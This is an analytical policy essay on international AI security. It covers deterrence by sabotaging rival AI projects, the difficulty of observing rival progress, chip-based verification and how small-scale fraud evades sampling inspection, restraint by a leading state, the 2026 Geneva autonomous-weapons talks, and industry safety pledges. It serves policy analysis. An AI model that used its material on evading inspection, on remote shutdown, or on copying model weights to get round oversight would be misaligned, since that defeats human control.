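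Two parts of the proposal also conflict. It calls for AI companies to repair known flaws in their systems, to keep powerful models away from terrorists. It also calls for states to be able to break into those companies, as a deterrent. According to the proposal, a break-in may take only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. Intelligence services can keep such flaws secret, but defensive programmes like Project Glasswing aim to find and repair them. The better these programmes work, the more a saboteur has to rely on insiders or missiles.

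### When sabotage pays

A state gains from sabotage if the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of the operation plus the expected loss from a war it might start:

*q × p × L > C + w × W*

Here q is the chance that the sabotage works, and p is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise cause a loss of size L. The operation costs C, and w is the chance that it starts a war, which would cause a loss of size W.

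Suppose a state has a 0.3 chance of losing 100 units if its rival's project goes ahead, an expected loss of 30. Attempting sabotage uses 2 units and carries a 0.1 chance of a war that would lose the state another 80, an expected loss of 10 in total. Sabotage is therefore worth attempting only if its chance of success is above one in three. If the project occupies one large site and the chance is 0.5, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 15. If companies spread the work over many private sites and the chance falls to 0.2, it prevents an expected loss of only 6, so the rival has little reason to take the threat seriously.

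Deterrence also requires the leader to prefer stopping to continuing. Suppose the leader's project costs 10 and has a 0.3 chance of a gain worth 100, and that the leader, too, would lose 80 in a war.

| Type of sabotage | Chance of success | Chance of war | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost | Does it pay? | Leader's expected gain from going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack on one large site | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 10 | Yes | −3 |
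| Open attack on many private sites | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 | 10 | No | 20 |
| Quiet cyberattack on one large site | 0.5 | 0.01 | 15 | 2.8 | Yes | 4.2 |

If the leader's project is at one large site and the rival threatens an open attack, the rival would carry out its threat, so the leader does better to stop. A quiet cyberattack is more attractive to the rival because it is unlikely to start a war, but that also makes it less frightening to the leader, who continues the project and accepts the risk of sabotage. The quiet attack would deter the leader only if its chance of success were above 64 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyberattacks partly because they do little diplomatic damage, but in this example much of the deterrence comes from the danger of war.

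### Hidden progress and unclear red lines

MAIM depends on states being able to observe one another's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres, one of which is training a dangerous system, and a foreign intelligence agency judges each site correctly 90 per cent of the time. On average, the agency will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About two in three alarms would point to a harmless site, which might be running software for hospitals or banks. Much of the harm from such mistakes would fall on private data centres and their customers.

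The paper's main remedy is inspection. It suggests that an AI system could examine a data centre's code and commands on the spot, then report only whether the facility was building a prohibited kind of model. This would protect trade secrets and classified work, but the paper calls the idea speculative. Such an inspection would also need either the owner's cooperation or a law that compelled it.

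Even a well-informed state has to decide when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI has no comparable event because models improve gradually. A laboratory may hand over a tenth of its research to them, then half, without there being a day when a rival would clearly be justified in attacking.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts MAIM's account of the danger but calls its red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage can deny a rival progress. If sabotage only delays a project, a state may have to repeat it. If five attacks each independently carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be 41 per cent.

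Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage, and look to stabilising measures to manage the danger. This argument supports MAIM better as a prediction than as a policy. States may well be tempted to sabotage each other's projects, but if they cannot tell which projects are dangerous, their threats could start a war without stopping the dangerous ones.

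### How decisive would a lead be?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the US research organisation RAND, gives several conflicting accounts of the fear on which MAIM rests. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely attack a nuclear power. Even if missile defences became perfect, in his view, an enemy could smuggle in small nuclear bombs as traffickers smuggle drugs. No AI could foresee which plan a general would choose by tossing a coin. No government could rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, so it could not know whether its simulations were right.

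If Fearon is correct, falling behind does less harm than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, and the case for sabotage is weaker. In the earlier example, halving the possible loss to 50 would reduce the benefit of openly attacking one large site from 15 to 7.5, which is below the expected cost of 10. Fearon worries more that AI will give individuals and small groups access to biological and chemical weapons.

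But Karl Mueller of RAND warns that a government might attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to become invincible. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI could do in war. He concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate, and that the American government has a small voice compared with theirs. Private programmes can thus increase a rival's fear simply through their advertising.

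Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to sabotage American projects. It might prefer to let the Americans make the discoveries, then steal them and put them to better use, in which case sabotage would destroy what it hoped to copy. If China did want to attack, a threat to retaliate in kind might not stop it, because a state that is behind may gladly lose its own weaker AI sector if the leader loses its stronger one. The size and variety of the American sector already make it hard to disable. Deliberately making it vulnerable to reassure China would be difficult because private companies own most of it.

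Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before advanced AI arrives, when nobody knows how far their rivals have got, and that a fast and fairly open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners. He notes that companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 were describing external tests that lasted only days or weeks.

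Their forecasts explain part of the disagreement. Kreps expects artificial general intelligence in 15 to 30 years, a long time to live with uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. His argument has more evidence behind it, since companies were already shortening their tests. Her argument depends on rivals being open with each other during a race, and she admits that a state that discloses its progress may be at a disadvantage if another hides its own.

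Brundage would allow military threats as a last resort, and only against a party that had violated a defined safety standard. Such a standard would be the red line that critics say MAIM lacks, if states could verify compliance.

### Chips that can prove how they are used

Two other contributors to the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, think arms control of AI itself is unworkable because civilian and military systems look almost identical, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that gives military AI recognisable features, such as special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government customers and avoid being shut out of markets. A laboratory that needed neither those customers nor those markets could stay outside, and the scheme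 would not limit the training of powerful civilian models.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes making inspection less intrusive by building it into the chips. A second processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would produce statements about the chip's use that outsiders could check. In a verification-only scheme, owners could use their chips as they liked, but would face penalties if they could not show that they had kept to the rules. In an enforcement scheme, the chips would block uses that broke the rules. Some versions would also let an outside authority shut down a particular owner's chips. That would stop a dangerous project without a missile strike, but whoever could shut down the chips would have power over everyone who depended on them.

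Rivals would first have to trust the device. Some people have speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, so China would have good reason to suspect an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs supply its own processor, and that the device lock if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for thorough testing.

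Sampling works much better against large frauds than small ones. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. The chance falls to about 10 per cent for 100 devices and 0.1 per cent for a single device. A secret project to train a leading model needs many compromised chips, but a thief might need only one to copy a finished model out of the system.

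Chips made without the second processor are another gap. A few multinational companies hold most of them in large data centres and keep records for export controls, so Aarne and Petrie expect a census could find the great majority. The census could not prove that a government had no secret data centre, partly because the government might make companies falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, which are too scattered for a large project to collect unnoticed. They rely on intelligence agencies to look for whatever the inspectors miss.

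Verified chips can show whether a training run followed an agreed rule, but not what a government will do with the results. For example, a permitted model might help design a better battery, which a navy could then put in its submarines.

If all new data-centre chips carried the device, the rules would apply to whoever owned the chips, whether a donor-funded laboratory, Google or an army. A scheme that covered only certain facilities would miss a new laboratory elsewhere. Under either scheme, governments would have to agree on the rules and compel manufacturers to comply, and older chips would remain in use for years.

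### How a leading state could show restraint

Other states might still fear a country that leads in AI, even if all its chips passed inspection. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their independence. They call such a use "trampling". Hendrycks and Khoja hold that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

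Promises are weak because domination might be worth more than any penalty that seems large today, and because a government's intentions may change once it has far more power. Patell and Guest use a formal model to compare ways of making promises costly. Suppose that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking a promise of restraint. Spending 10 now on reassurance would not prove that a government is peaceful, because an aggressive one would spend it too, avoid an attack and collect the 100 later. Regular payments fail for the same reason. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as the gain, so a loss of reputation worth 40 would not stop the aggressive government. Even a large enough penalty would not show rivals which kind of government they faced,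 since both kinds would make the promise and keep it.

The United States could create such a penalty by putting up a deposit that it would forfeit if it broke its word. For example, it could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit might be too small to deter it, and a country strong enough to trample its rivals might be able to take the deposit back by force.

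Patell and Guest also describe steps that need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. Congress could tighten its control over covert action and secret weapons programmes, but it would need to word the rules carefully. One bill proposed in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by machines that lasted only hours and involved no soldiers. New rules could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that the United States already had such weapons.

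More speculatively, engineers might build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But the owner would have a reason to trick them into detecting an attack that hasn't happened. Special chips might instead prevent models from having the most threatening abilities. The researchers working on such chips estimated in 2025 that developing them could take several years.

None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain that the United States would become dominant and had bad intentions. Most rivals will be less certain, and so easier to reassure. In the sabotage example, openly attacking one large site is no longer worthwhile once the rival's estimate of its chance of loss falls from 0.3 to below 0.2. The United States would not have to remove the rival's fear entirely, although it could not directly measure how much remained.

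Most of these measures would bind only the government. Patell and Guest defend this focus because the armed forces would be the ones to act against rivals, if necessary with capabilities bought from companies. But rivals may not distinguish between the American government and private companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. To reassure such rivals, an American commitment would have to cover private laboratories too.

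Some of the measures also depend on companies. Developers write the model specifications, and the government would have to buy, borrow or requisition many of the chips for a deposit abroad. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic gives foreign governments reason to doubt that a sovereignty rule would survive a war. Congress could require such a rule in every model sold to the armed forces, but it would have much less control over a laboratory that private donors financed in another country.

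## The Geneva weapons talks, the US–China dialogue and industry pledges

One government's restraint reassures its rivals only while it lasts. A shared agreement may last longer, because a party that breaks it gives the others an excuse to do the same. In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They agreed to write a document by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. Two months earlier, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI, and the leading American AI companies had made their own pledges.

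### How the treaty mandate shrank

States adopted the convention in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. They add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, which binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which has 111 members, banned the weapon before armies had used it. States have added no protocol since 2003.

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Attackers must tell civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Supporters of a treaty also want specific prohibitions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to begin negotiating these prohibitions in a video message on the first day of the talks, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument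 for ‘killer robots’* (2026).

The convention's members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. If each of the 128 members were 99 per cent likely to accept a text and decided independently, all of them would accept it only 28 per cent of the time. Human Rights Watch (2022) judged a treaty unlikely under this convention because of the consensus rule, the lack of deadlines and the members' differing aims. At the previous review conference, in 2021, members could agree only on ten more days of talks, according to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

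Before the 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. Their text set a timetable but left the prohibitions to the negotiators (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested allowing an extra year (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States wanted a non-binding document. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 compares these proposals with the final decision in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

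| | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year, 30 in all |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year, 20 in all |

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision is reasonable, since a treaty written around today's drones could soon be out of date. The argument about speed is weaker, because the United States wanted three years to write a first version, more time than the treaty's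 supporters wanted for a binding text.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed during the closed meetings. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its main clauses had rival wording beside them. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". The Russians reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

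Løvold's publication openly favours a treaty, and the final document does not name the states that objected. However, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Khaama Press, citing Reuters, lists Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of the plan for binding rules.

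Under the adopted mandate, the convention's expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. In 2028 the group must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could still be a binding protocol. Its 2021 mandate was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reproduced in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the members asked it for the elements of an instrument. The group has therefore taken five years to move from considering possible measures to drafting a text.

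The verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a UN resolution that created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, and it could vote if consensus failed. The Geneva group has no such certainty about its task and must adopt its report by consensus. The weapons convention's members must then agree, also by consensus, to turn the report into law. The group also has fewer meeting days than any of the rival proposals would have given it.

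Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the group can now draft a text but any member can stop it from becoming law.

### What the definition leaves out

The conference also endorsed points that the expert group had adopted in September. According to 日本時事新聞, they cover weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening, with potentially lethal results. They exclude any weapon for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time.

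Most of the systems used in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine would probably fall outside this definition, because a person approves each strike or selects each target. Russia's V2U drone would probably meet the definition if it works as Ukrainian intelligence says.

For weapons that meet the definition, the group wants states to limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, keep a way of stopping the weapon where feasible, and guard against automation bias. It also agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The Red Cross objected that these points mostly restate general principles. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support in the expert group, but the final text omits it.

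### A vote in New York and a summit in Spain

On 29 October, less than three weeks before the conference, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee urged the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023.

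The committee decides by majority, so no state could veto the resolution, but the committee can only make requests. The vote overstates support for a treaty because the resolution left open whether the instrument should be binding. In Geneva, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press.

Voluntary rules had also lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on the subject in A Coruña, Spain, but Reuters reported that only 35 signed its declaration. The declaration set out 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

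The summit's principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover the targeting software that the Geneva definition leaves out. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

### Washington and Beijing

China would give up little under the ban it supports on fully autonomous weapons. It has favoured banning their use since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might cover none in service. To qualify, a weapon must, among other conditions, be impossible to stop once started and learn in ways that exceed human expectations, and few commanders would want such a weapon.

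The main agreement between the United States and China on military AI is a statement from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also spoke of developing military AI prudently but did not say what that ruled out, and neither government offered the other a way to verify its compliance.

The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is fairly believable even without inspections, since no leader has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. But it covers only the decision itself, not the advice a language model might give beforehand.

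The United States and China held a round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The names could reflect different agendas, because talks on superintelligence would deal mainly with future frontier models, while talks on AI could include drones and targeting software. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place on time.

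An incident channel commits each side to talk but does not limit any weapon. It could still prevent a mistake, such as the American misidentification of a Chinese ship, from growing into a confrontation. It works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

### What the companies promised

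*Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter published in July 2026, cannot bind the employees' companies or those companies' military customers, and it gives outsiders nothing to inspect. Employees have some influence, but Project Maven continued after Google left it.

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

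Evaluators can examine one company's work whatever its competitors do. Coordinating the pace of development is harder. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, so the companies would probably need the government's help. Developers abroad would also have to slow down. If they didn't, a six-month American pause could use up most or all of the four-to-seven-month lead that closed models had over open-weight ones in cyber skills.

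On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor is a better check than a company's own word, but how much better depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anyone publishes the findings.

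Sixteen companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for protecting the models' trained parameters from theft, a promise that a government worried about foreign spies would consider among the most important. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a low score took no precautions or kept them secret.

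### Treaties without companies, pledges without armies

| | What the parties promised | Military use | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva mandate | To draft an instrument by 2028 | Autonomous weapons only | Nobody yet |
| A Coruña declaration | To follow 20 principles | Yes | Each government itself |
| Biden–Xi statement | To keep nuclear decisions in human hands | That decision, plus general prudence | Nobody |
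| US–China dialogue and channel | To talk and to report incidents | No limits | Each side can see whether the other responds |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | To admit outside experts | At most indirectly | The evaluators |
| White House accord | To improve internal controls | At most indirectly | An external auditor |

Governments made all the promises about military use. A treaty applies to a company only if the company's government passes a law or writes the rule into a contract. This can work. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must apply its rules to everyone on their territory, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants. The Geneva mandate contains no comparable system for AI developers.

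Such a system would also be harder to design for AI. Fujimoto and Benz summarise three ways AI differs from nuclear weapons: private companies lead its development, small laboratories can make advances with little physical infrastructure, and the technology may change while diplomats are negotiating. A laboratory that trains a general-purpose model has not built a weapon under the Geneva definition, but a customer can turn the model into one later, perhaps after downloading it for free. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons aimed at people could spread to armed groups and criminals, who do not sign treaties.

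The companies' pledges have the opposite weakness. Outside evaluators can test a model before delivery, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and its auditor would not see it either. Palantir and Eric Schmidt's drone company are not among the six companies in the White House accord. The accord also did not address the dispute over military use, although Anthropic signed it only four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit.

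Governments could close part of the gap by requiring outside evaluators with security clearances to test every model their armed forces buy. That would help find unreliable systems, but a rival government would have no reason to trust the results unless it could take part in the tests.

### Openness first, or law first?

Confidence-building measures reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation, without requiring states to give up weapons. Examples include hotlines, notice of military exercises and agreed procedures for accidents. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, and cite a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and colleagues that the leading AI countries begin with such measures.

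One argument for this order is that openness is easier to verify than a ban. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors do not yet have a comparable instrument for determining whether an AI system is dangerous, though specially designed chips might eventually reveal how their owners use them. By contrast, a state knows immediately whether its rival gave notice of an exercise or answered a call.

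Conventional arms control in Europe began with openness about military exercises. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to announce those involving more than 25,000 troops. They accepted inspections on one another's territory in 1986, and in 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft. The early measures gave the two alliances practice in checking on each other, but Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy did at least as much to make the treaty possible.

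Supporters of immediate negotiations reply that another 15 years would be far too slow. The convention's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have both put AI-guided drones into service. Each year of use gives armies and manufacturers more to lose from a ban. States were able to ban blinding lasers partly because no army depended on them. Governments that expect to lead in autonomous weapons therefore have a reason to prefer long discussions and voluntary guidelines.

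The states that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the convention, as others did over landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. Russia and the United States could not veto the result, but they could refuse to join. In 2024 the Japanese government argued that effective rules need the participation of countries with advanced technology. The landmine treaty supports this argument. Since 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have decided to leave it because they fear Russia, which never joined.

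Confidence-building measures and binding law address different dangers, so states could pursue both. A hotline might stop a false alarm between Washington and Beijing, but it would not protect a soldier trying to surrender to a drone, who needs a rule about the weapon itself. The United States declined to sign a non-binding document in Spain, then told the Geneva conference nine months later that a non-binding document would be best. Its support for voluntary rules would be more convincing if it had signed the ones on offer.
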